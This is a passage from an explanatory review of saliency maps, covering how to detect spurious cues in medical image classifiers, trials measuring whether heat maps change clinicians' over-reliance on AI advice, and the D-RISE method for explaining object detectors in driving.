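For each cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The second classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the remaining 30 of each. In theory, its loss measures how far apart the two sets of explanations are:

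$$\text{loss} \approx 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits if spurious and normal models produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 bit if the two distributions never overlap. The approximation requires a nearly perfect classifier, which they seldom had, so they report the classifier's accuracy instead, where 0.5 is chance level.

They first checked the similarity measures used by Adebayo and colleagues. They constructed ideal maps, which mark the stripe or its usual place whenever a perfect explanation would, and compared them with maps of pure noise. The unknown-cue similarity was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one. The second classifier's accuracy was 0.823 for the ideal maps and 0.512 for the noise. The similarity result is a good reason to give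 those scores little weight on either side of the argument.

With real Integrated Gradients maps on two shape datasets, accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 for dSprites and 0.99 to 1.00 for 3dshapes. For images that contained no cue and belonged to classes the cue had never accompanied, accuracy on 3dshapes was still at least 0.98, even though a person could see no sign of the cue in the maps. On dSprites it was only 0.59 to 0.69.

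This is of limited help to a developer who suspects a single model. The second classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue it later had to detect, and anyone able to train those models already knows the cue. A classifier trained to detect squares might miss stripes. The spurious and normal models were also trained on different images, which could make their maps differ in ways that have little to do with reliance on the cue. Cardozo and colleagues showed that, for simple images, saliency maps contain information about whether a model relies on a spurious cue, but they did not provide a way to extract it when the cue is unknown. Their result is compatible with the user study because its participants inspected the maps only by eye.

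### Searching many maps at once

A developer who looks at saliency maps one at a time may never see a film that contains the spurious cue. If a cue appears on 1 per cent of films, the chance that 50 random films all lack it is $0.99^{50}$, about 60 per cent. The developer would have to check 299 films to get that chance below 5 per cent.

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts a large number of maps into groups for a person to inspect. In the version that Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, describe, the software first computes how alike each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is:

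$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The method links each saliency map to its nearest neighbours, uses the eigenvectors of the resulting network to give each map a few coordinates, and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm on those coordinates. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to one way the model reaches its answer.

On the horse photographs, SpRAy produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in portrait pictures, and tags in landscape pictures. It also led Lapuschkin and colleagues to a cue they had missed when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by eye. Their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, usually plain blue sky, that the software had added to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is the best evidence that maps can help find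 a cue nobody suspects.

The tag ended up in two groups, presumably because its position differed between portrait and landscape pictures. Position matters because, under the formula, two maps that mark the same token in opposite corners are as far apart as a map of the token and a map of an equally bright patch of lung. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes the method as limited to well-localised cues that appear in similar places. It recommends clustering the relevance of the network's internal features instead, because a feature can respond to a token wherever the token appears. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful segments and tabulates the average attribution of each. In tests on two collections of photographs, the tables revealed cues that appeared in only a small fraction of images.

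Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with 1,000 images per dataset and cues that matched the label up to 98 per cent of the time. Each group of exceptions then had only 8 training and 2 validation images. SpRAy struggled with this imbalance and with complex features. This is worrying for hospitals, where data are often scarce. If nearly every pneumonia film has the token, the maps for pneumonia may form a single cluster that doesn't stand out.

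Other recent methods look for cues that people cannot see. For example, a network can often recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan, and may use it to predict a disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) computes correlations over many maps to find the regions linked to such an attribute, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps to show where the model repeatedly relies on the attribute. Both need the user to name the attribute first, so they can only locate cues that someone already suspects.

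### Testing a suspected cue

The studies above support using maps to suggest a cue, and then testing it on the model itself. For the pneumonia classifier, the procedure could run as follows:

1. **Look for warning signs.** Test the classifier on films from other hospitals. Compute maps for several hundred films, including its mistakes, and cluster them.
2. **Write down the hypothesis.** Name the cue, the property that matters and the direction of its effect, for example: "A metal token in the corner raises the pneumonia score."
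3. **Insert the cue.** Paste the token onto clean films, especially those of healthy patients.
4. **Remove the cue.** Paint over the token on films that have it, using plausible background.
5. **Run controls.** Repeat both edits with random patches of the same size, and with a bright object of a different shape.
6. **Measure the output.** Report the change in log odds, the share of films that change class, and the same figures for the controls.
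7. **Check on real films.** Compare accuracy on films with and without tokens, including films from hospitals that do not use them.

The property in the second step matters because the model may be responding to something other than an object's presence. Delzer and Bender watermarked every photograph in a collection of faces and made the watermark bolder on most of the smiling ones. The maps correctly marked the watermark, but the cue was its opacity. Someone who checked only for the watermark's presence would find it on every face and might dismiss it.

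Inserting the token and removing it can give different results, so the tester should run both tests. Let $a$ and $b$ again be the signals from the token and the lung, each now 0 or 1. If the score is $\max(a, b)$, removing the token from a sick patient's film changes nothing, but adding it to a healthy patient's film raises the score from 0 to 1. If the score is $\min(a, b)$, adding the token to a healthy patient's film changes nothing, but removing it from a sick patient's film lowers the score from 1 to 0.

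Log odds are useful because probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly move even when the evidence changes a lot. A fall from 0.93 to 0.40 is a change of about 3 in log odds, and so is a fall from 0.999 to 0.98. The spurious score summarises the insertion test well, but a low score has a margin of error. If none of 200 films changes class, the true rate of class changes could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, the usual 95 per cent upper bound.

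### Cues that this procedure can miss

The results for the blurred background suggest that a cue without a specific location is hard to find in a saliency map, and it may be easier to look for it in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of the whole image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 films from the others, the property could serve as a shortcut. Tests with these networks revealed sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. The tests show which shortcuts a model could exploit, but a developer would still have to vary the sharpness of films to find out whether a particular model relies on it.

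The cue may also be missing from the image being inspected. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a red patch to the training images of a classifier for sheep and cows. When the classifier mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason because the patch was not in the image. Tracing the prediction back to the most influential training images revealed the reason.

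Some suspected cues are hard to edit. A tester can't paint over a patient's sex, and moving the shoulders in an X-ray also changes the anatomy around them. For these cues, the tester has to compare groups of real patients who differ in the suspected cue but are otherwise as similar as possible. This requires more X-rays, and the groups may still differ in other ways.

Testing at other hospitals does not reliably reveal the spurious cues that the edits miss. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, on films from new hospitals. A COVID-19 detector could rely on either cue and remain accurate at those hospitals. If every hospital in the test X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model that has only learned to recognise portable films will do well at all of them.

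## Measuring how maps change people's reliance on the model

Some faults get past every test of the model, leaving the radiologist as the last safeguard. If the classifier gives a healthy patient a score of 0.93 for pneumonia, the radiologist may still notice that the lungs are clear. A red patch over the lung on a saliency map could make that more likely, by showing the radiologist where to look, or less likely, by making the score seem well founded. The effect can't be determined from the map alone, so it has to be measured in experiments with radiologists.

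### A design that can detect overtrust

Readers need to see both right and wrong advice from the model, each with and without a map. The invented figures below show the share of films that readers diagnose correctly, for three maps with different effects.

| What readers see | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 85% | 40% |
| Prediction and a map that makes them follow the model more | 93% | 30% |
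| Prediction and a map that makes them follow it less | 78% | 50% |
| Prediction and a map that helps them tell good advice from bad | 90% | 48% |

In a trial that used only correct advice, the map that causes overtrust would rank first, because it has the highest score in the middle column. Accuracy under correct advice does not measure over-reliance, because a reader who copied every suggestion without looking at the film would score 100 per cent.

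*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known experiment in which Susanne Gaube's team showed chest X-rays with and without annotations to 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. The annotations made the non-radiologists more accurate. But the title of Gaube's paper restricts this benefit to correct advice, so the result doesn't show how much physicians over-rely on the model when its advice is wrong.

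Researchers can measure reliance more finely if readers decide once before the advice and again after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls reliance appropriate when people follow the AI where it is correct and refrain where it is not. Two rates capture this, with $n$ for the number of cases:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{n(\text{first wrong, advice right, finally right})}{n(\text{first wrong, advice right})}$$

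$$\text{RSR} = \frac{n(\text{first right, advice wrong, finally right})}{n(\text{first right, advice wrong})}$$

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often readers switch to the model's correct answer when their own answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep their own correct answer when the model's advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the model has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. A map that causes overtrust raises RAIR and lowers RSR.

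Asking people to rate explanations is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. Clinicians may say they are sceptical of AI advice and still rely on it, according to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025). In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a prescribing experiment in which how useful doctors considered the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them. The 200-person study on planted cues also collected ratings, so it cannot show what participants would have done with a wrong prediction.

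### Wrong advice with and without an explanation

Doctors follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and others, in which 27 radiologists received deliberately incorrect AI suggestions on 12 of 40 cases. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. So if doctors follow a wrong prediction shown with a heat map, their hospital can't attribute this to the map until it knows how many would have followed the prediction alone.

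A randomised trial across 13 US states made that comparison. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from a systematically biased one, and were randomly assigned to see them with or without image-based explanations. The table gives the change from the unaided score, in percentage points.

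| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss (calculated from unrounded figures), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The estimate is a small improvement, so it does not suggest that explanations make the damage worse, but the interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that they help clinicians catch a biased model. It does not establish that explanations have no effect either, because the interval also includes a recovery of 7.2 points, almost two thirds of the loss.

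A second trial, with 220 US physicians, compared two kinds of explanation. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, six with correct advice and two with incorrect. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly informed the advice. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, which the software supposedly found similar.

| Explanation | Accuracy, advice right | Accuracy, advice wrong |
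|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical image | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Wrong advice was assigned to films at random, so both columns cover the same eight films. Most of the gap between the columns must therefore come from the advice. On a film showing a dislocated joint at the collarbone, all 75 physicians who saw correct advice with a box got it right, compared with 3 of the 23 who saw incorrect advice with a box.

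Participants did better with boxes than with typical images when the advice was right, but the difference under wrong advice was not statistically significant. The trial had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether boxes are better or worse than a prediction alone. The boxes were drawn by hand by expert radiologists, so they resemble a good saliency map at best, and a blurred Grad-CAM patch might have a different effect.

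### When the average favours the boxes

A hospital that had to choose between the two displays could start from the point estimates. If the model is right on a share $p$ of films, the boxes give higher average accuracy when

$$92.8p + 23.6(1-p) > 85.3p + 26.1(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $7.5p > 2.5(1-p)$, or $p > 0.25$. Any model worth deploying passes that easily. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, boxes would produce about 67 more correct diagnoses in 1,000 films where the model is right, and lose two or three where it is wrong.

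The 2.5-point loss is uncertain because it comes from only 429 readings. Treating those readings as independent gives a rough 95 per cent interval from 11 points worse to 6 points better. If the loss were 11 points, the break-even would rise to 59 per cent, which most products would still pass.

The harm depends on which of the model's errors doctors fail to catch. A classifier that relies on the metal token might be right on 95 per cent of all films but only 10 per cent of the pneumonia films that lack the token. On the same estimates, the boxes would lower accuracy by 1.5 points for those patients, who most need a doctor to disagree with the model. Average accuracy over all films doesn't show this loss, and it gives a missed collapsed lung the same weight as an unnecessary follow-up scan.

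### Heat maps, similar images and written explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) included a group that saw the model's prediction without an explanation, which the 220-physician trial lacked. The study asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs each, with advice from a model that was right on ten and wrong on two. One group saw only the prediction and its confidence. The others also saw one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the predicted label, or text from a language model. The table shows how much the advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

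| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Both effects grow from row to row in rough proportion, with the gain between 59 and 64 per cent of the loss in every row. The explanations seem to have made people rely more on the advice without making them much better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* similarly summarises earlier research as showing that explanations make people follow advice more often without helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

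For Grad-CAM, however, the results differ from those for the prediction alone by less than one point in either direction, so they are not evidence of overtrust. Only the written explanations did significantly more harm than the prediction alone when the AI was wrong. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner, but his data support this much better for text than for heat maps.

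Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong predictions had little effect on these doctors, whichever explanation they saw. Expertise may partly explain this, since medical students relied on the AI more in the same task. But the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, so the whole experiment probably included only about 44 cases where a physician knew the right answer and the AI was wrong. That is too few to conclude that doctors can resist a misleading map.

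Grad-CAM did raise the physicians' confidence significantly, which the bare prediction did not, although the bare prediction improved their accuracy the most.

Text also did more harm than maps in a chest X-ray study with 85 healthcare practitioners. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that written explanations caused significant over-reliance, and that adding saliency maps to the text reduced it. With both, readers can check the text against the highlighted location, which gives them at least one way to notice an error.

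### Evidence that maps help

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, reports the most favourable result for heat maps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds at least a month apart: unaided, with AI advice, and with advice plus a Grad-CAM map. In 30 per cent of cases, the team shifted the advice by one category on the scale that radiologists use to grade suspicion. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when the altered advice appeared before the radiologists made their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings without maps (36.1 per cent) and 32 of 180 with them (17.8 per cent).

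The study design could have produced some of this large drop. The maps always came in the last round, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. The team had also altered the advice but not the model. If Grad-CAM explained the model's original answer, the map may have conflicted with the altered advice and revealed the error. When a deployed model makes a mistake, the map explains that mistake, so it may not conflict with the advice.

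*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024; published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026) reports a larger crossover trial. Fifty radiologists and 75 novices (other physicians and trainees) looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. Each read every scan in three separate sessions: one with no AI, one with a prediction alone, and one with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) did more harm than following incorrect advice. Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on the harder scans with a bleed.

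In *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), the AI's advice was right in 80 per cent of cases. When the advice was correct and annotated, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI (95 per cent interval 1.49 to 2.28). That ratio combines the benefits of the advice and the annotation, so the annotation accounts for only part of the increase.

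Under-reliance may have done more harm partly because each reader had 40 chances to reject good advice and only 10 to accept bad advice. A reader who rejected good advice in one case out of ten would get four diagnoses wrong, as many as a reader who accepted bad advice in four cases out of ten. In practice good models are right even more often, so under-reliance may well harm more patients in total. This is a serious argument for showing annotations, but over-reliance may still be common when the model is wrong.

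*Calibrating Reliance* also found that people failed to use good advice more often than they misused bad advice. The study covered more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI and endoscopy. They decided first and saw the advice afterwards, which raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

Poor maps can make this worse. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists looked at saliency maps from a model for diagnosing muscle disease and complained that the highlights were broad and generic. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two partly distrusted it. If the model was accurate, its maps would have led them to ignore good advice.

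#### What 51 studies add

The literature as a whole looks favourable to explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of which used attribution methods. Of the 33 that measured trust explicitly, 24 reported an increase. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit.

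Some of that benefit comes from the predictions. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time unaided, 87.7 per cent with predictions and 88.5 per cent with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding the maps was not significant. In the only live deployment among the review's eight most reliable studies, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

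Only six of the 51 studies tested safety explicitly, for example by including cases where the model was wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found mixed effects and one found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model's advice in 86 per cent of deliberately misclassified cases. The other found that more detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 28 clinicians. The median study had ten clinicians, and the review rated 31 studies at high risk of bias. The many reports of higher trust therefore cannot make up for how few studies tested wrong advice.

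### Readers who respond in opposite ways

Explanations can also mislead some readers even when the average error falls. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from each of 65 ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and then with added explanations that combined heat maps with parts of similar training images. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with explanations. The second drop was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations than without.

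One participant agreed with the model on 49 per cent of images before seeing the explanations and 98 per cent after. Another's agreement fell from 97 per cent to 69. Two agreed every time in both stages, so explanations could not have increased their reliance. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not choose a display for each doctor using a questionnaire based on these factors.

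Nicolson and colleagues count a decision as over-reliance if the participant relied on the model when their own estimate was better, and as under-reliance if they did not rely on the model when its estimate was better. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the group would have done better by copying it. Explanations raised confidence slightly but did not significantly change trust or overall reliance.

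### Why a map might stop people from checking

Readers may take a sensible-looking map as proof that the model is competent. Whether they should depends on how often wrong predictions come with equally sensible maps. Suppose the model is right on 80 per cent of films. Let $a$ be the share of right predictions whose maps look plausible, and $b$ the share of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{plausible map}) = \frac{0.8a}{0.8a + 0.2b}$$

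If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, the probability stays at 0.8, so the map should not change anyone's estimate. A reader who wrongly assumes that $b$ is 0.2 will put the probability at 0.95. That estimate would be justified if $b$ really were 0.2, so a rise in trust is not in itself a fault.

A developer can estimate $a$ and $b$ with little effort by asking clinicians to rate maps without telling them which predictions were correct. The PulmoX-Net evaluation used only correctly classified films, so it gives an estimate of $a$ but not of $b$.

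*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that people judge a model by its maps. Twelve UK radiographers who interpret X-rays as part of their job each read 18 examinations, saw Grad-CAM maps and then saw the model's diagnosis. Their trust correlated more strongly with how well the map matched the abnormality they had found themselves (0.5 to 0.6) than with whether they agreed with the diagnosis (0.3 to 0.4). They rejected the maps in 45.8 per cent of abnormal cases, although they agreed with the diagnosis on 86.7 per cent of examinations. In this setting, too little trust was a more likely result than too much. The study does not measure over-reliance, because the radiographers only said whether they would change their minds, and hardly any would.

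A visible sign of support can strongly affect how much people rely on a model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that RAIR was 34 per cent for language-model answers without a supporting citation and 77 per cent for answers with one, while RSR fell from 92 to 35 per cent. Physicians were more likely to accept good advice when it came with a citation, but also less likely to reject bad advice. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, and a citation is not a heat map, but a trial of maps should check for the same pattern.

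#### Less time spent looking

A map could also lead physicians to skip the search that would have caught the error. In the 220-physician trial, they spent about 19 seconds on advice with boxes and 23 seconds on advice with typical images. They also moved towards the advice more quickly with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. The speed helps in a busy department, but physicians who accept wrong advice faster have probably checked it less.

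In a mammography eye-tracking experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had missed a cancer, and they looked at these cases less often and more briefly. The experiment tested AI prompts and did not isolate the effect of saliency maps, but it suggests a limit of any display that marks suspicious regions. A model that misses a cancer is unlikely to mark it, and the reader may take the missing mark as a sign that the area needs no further checking.

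#### The cost of verifying

A simple model of the decision brings these effects together. A reader has reason to check when

$$q\,d\,L > c$$

where $q$ is the chance they give to the model being wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would reveal the error, $L$ is the harm it would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of checking. A plausible map lowers $q$, which discourages checking. A precise mark lowers $c$, because the reader knows where to look, and raises $d$ if the error is visible there. A box around a supposed lung nodule can therefore help a radiologist reject a false alarm. It does much less for a model that has the right location and the wrong disease, or that has missed the disease altogether.

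Checking takes effort even with a good display. Annotations in the head CT trial did not significantly reduce reading time. In the studies Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, some clinicians did not use explanations to find errors. Some skipped the explanations because they caused delays or seemed redundant, and others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought.

### Remedies that change the display or the routine

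#### Deciding before seeing the advice

If radiologists record their own reading before seeing the model's advice, the model cannot influence that reading, but they can still abandon a correct one afterwards. In the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, readers who decided first switched to the altered advice in 33.9 per cent of cases without maps, only slightly less often than readers who saw the advice first followed it (36.1 per cent). Maps reduced the switching rate to 17.2 per cent, but the same doubts about the study's design apply.

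Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them clear evidence for letting people decide first. Whether people decided before or after seeing the AI's advice made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians. Among lay people, the share who were wrong whenever the AI was wrong was 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw the advice first, but that difference was not significant after adjustment. This measure is also crude because each person saw only two wrong predictions. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 70 per cent of the time would still have a 9 per cent chance of being wrong both times.

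Stronger prompts to deliberate may work better. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites an experiment in which people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to review the case deliberately. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), ophthalmology residents already preferred to form an impression before turning on the heat map, and they asked for two or three points of interest instead of a full map.

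Whatever its effect on accuracy, recording the first reading also gives a hospital the data to calculate RAIR and RSR in routine use once the true diagnosis is known.

#### Showing similar past cases

A display could report how the model performed on similar past films. If the model was right on 14 of the 20 most similar, a radiologist has good reason to doubt a score of 0.93. Twenty films give only a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from about 46 to 88 per cent, but this estimate is more relevant to the patient than the model's average accuracy.

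Most experiments on examples have tested a weaker method, showing similar cases without the model's record on them. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* describes two studies by Chen and others in which non-experts judged tables of personal data and short biographies. Similar examples were the only explanation that improved performance overall in either study. In the task with tables, people who saw saliency explanations did worse than people who had no AI. Neither task used images, so the ranking may not carry over to X-rays.

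The similar images in Xu and colleagues' study all had the label that the model had predicted, so they would seem to support the prediction even if it was wrong. Lay people's accuracy fell by 17.0 points when the prediction was wrong. A better display would include true diagnoses and the model's mistakes, and would use a measure of similarity that does not come from the model alone. Otherwise, a classifier that relies on the metal token might retrieve other films that have tokens and that it classified correctly for the wrong reason.

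#### Showing the case for a rival diagnosis

In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, both studies with a positive safety result included a countermeasure. One added friction to the decision, and the other used contrasting "judicial" explanations. A display for chest X-rays could show the pneumonia map beside the map for fluid around the lung. If both mark the same patch, the reader learns that the location does not distinguish pneumonia from fluid.

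A pair of heat maps for competing diagnoses would need a common colour scale, because rescaling each map separately would make a diagnosis with almost no support look as convincing as the leading one. The positive result for contrasting explanations does not show that paired heat maps would work, because two maps take longer to read and a busy doctor may skip both.

#### Training readers or showing less

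Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by incorrect advice. This result does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Practice on the deployed model's mistakes, with immediate feedback, might teach more than a general course, and a hospital could test this with the same four-way design.

Another option is to leave the map out. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several displays on visual puzzles and found that the prediction provided most of the gain in accuracy, while heat maps added no detectable benefit. People recovered from 37.5 per cent of wrong predictions when they saw a probability, against 16.2 per cent when they saw a language model's explanation, but the differences between displays were just short of statistical significance ($p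 = 0.055$). A probability is easy to show, but it helps only if it matches how often the model is right.

### Which kind of overtrust the trials establish

The mammography experiments leave little doubt that clinicians over-rely on AI advice, and that experienced clinicians do so less but still do it. There is also good evidence that fluent written explanations increase over-reliance among lay people.

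It is reasonable to fear that a saliency map makes clinicians over-rely on the model more than the bare prediction would, but studies have not yet established this. The estimate slightly favoured the maps in the 457-clinician trial and strongly favoured them in the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues. The harm from more detailed breast cancer explanations and the faster acceptance of boxes are still reasons for concern, but neither result comes from comparing a computed heat map with a bare prediction.

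The existing trials are also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose that readers given wrong advice are right 30 per cent of the time without a map and 25 per cent of the time with one. A trial would need about 1,250 wrong-advice readings in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level. The 220-physician trial had 238 such readings in one group and 191 in the other. If each reader saw five wrong predictions, the new trial would need at least 250 readers per group, and more if the same reader tends to decide the same way each time. Detecting a drop of 10 points would take only about 290 readings per group, and a manufacturer that wants to claim its maps are safe to show could run a trial of that size.

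## Applying the checks to driving and robot perception

In the 220-physician trial, participants spent about 20 seconds on each piece of advice. A car at 30 miles per hour covers almost 270 metres in that time, so nobody can study a saliency map before the car has to brake. Saliency maps of driving models are mostly useful to developers and assessors who examine recorded drives, or to software that monitors the model automatically.

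An object detector's output is also more complicated than a pneumonia score. It is a list of objects, each with a box, a class and a confidence score. The pixels that lead the detector to classify an object as a pedestrian may differ from those that determine the lower edge of its box, so each part of the output can need its own map. Video arrives at perhaps 30 frames a second, and a map that changes abruptly between frames may reflect a change in the scene, in the features the model uses or only in the map. The most dangerous error is missing a pedestrian, and in that case the detector returns no box or score for that person that a map could explain.

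### Explaining one detection with D-RISE

LIME and RISE can be adapted to detectors, but *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that they explain only the class, not the location. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended RISE to explain both. Their method, D-RISE, needs only the ability to run the detector.

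Suppose the detector has found a pedestrian beside a parked van. D-RISE describes this target detection $d_t$ by its box $L_t$ and its class probabilities $P_t$. It then hides random parts of the frame and runs the detector again. The detector proposes many boxes $d_j$ for the masked frame, and D-RISE scores how closely each one matches the target:

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t \rVert \, \lVert P_j \rVert} \cdot O_j$$

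IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The middle factor compares the class probabilities, and $O_j$ is the detector's estimate that the box contains any object at all. (Detectors without such an estimate omit the last factor.) The best match becomes the weight of the mask, and the map is the weighted sum of the masks $m_n$:

$$M = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \, m_n, \qquad w_n = \max_j \, s\big(d_t, d_j^{(n)}\big)$$

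If the best match on one masked frame has factors of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, the weight is 0.68. Hiding the pedestrian's legs might halve the first factor because the new box stops at the waist. Hiding the head might halve the last factor. Both masks would then get a weight of 0.34, although a box that is too short and a pedestrian the detector almost misses are different problems for the software that plans the car's path. A developer can save the three factors separately and draw a map for each without running the detector again.

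Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks. One frame took about 70 seconds with the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card. At 70 seconds a frame, ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second would take almost six hours.

On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the brightest point of D-RISE's map fell inside the object's outline for 85 per cent of YOLOv3's detections, against 52 per cent for the gradient and 42 per cent for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly partly because one feature map in YOLOv3 serves several detections, so Grad-CAM's map of one person also highlights other people. The tests of faithfulness favoured D-RISE less clearly. Its insertion score was 0.562 against 0.456 for the gradient, but their deletion scores were almost equal, at 0.044 and 0.046. Both tests used D-RISE's own measure of similarity, which may have helped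 it.

The maps also showed detectors using things outside the bounding box, such as ski poles to detect skis and a tap to detect a sink. To test whether the maps reveal such cues, Petsiuk and colleagues put a blue dot at the top left corner of every box around a fire hydrant and trained YOLOv3 on the altered photographs. When they moved the dot onto the background, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant there, and D-RISE correctly marked the dot as the reason. This is good evidence that D-RISE can expose a visible cue that the developer already suspects. Petsiuk and colleagues also propose averaging the maps for all detections of a class, and the dot stood out in the average for hydrants.

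### Probing a missed pedestrian

D-RISE can take a target box that the detector didn't produce. A tester can draw a box around a pedestrian the detector missed, set the class to "pedestrian" and estimate which parts of the frame bring the detector's output closest to that target.

Checking the detector's raw proposals first makes sense because it takes only one run. Detectors discard proposals with low confidence and then remove boxes that overlap heavily with a stronger one, a step called non-maximum suppression. If a good box around the pedestrian scored 0.35 and the threshold was 0.5, the detector responded to the pedestrian, but too weakly. If the box scored 0.8, non-maximum suppression probably removed it, perhaps because another pedestrian stood in front.

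A saliency map can suggest what a detector responded to. In one photograph from Petsiuk and colleagues, the detector missed a backpack, but the map still highlighted its straps. They infer that the detector had learned useful features and that the failure probably came later in its processing. If the map had highlighted no relevant region, that would suggest the detector had never learned those features. But a rescaled map has a bright spot even if no masked frame produced a match above 0.02, so the tester should also report the raw weights.

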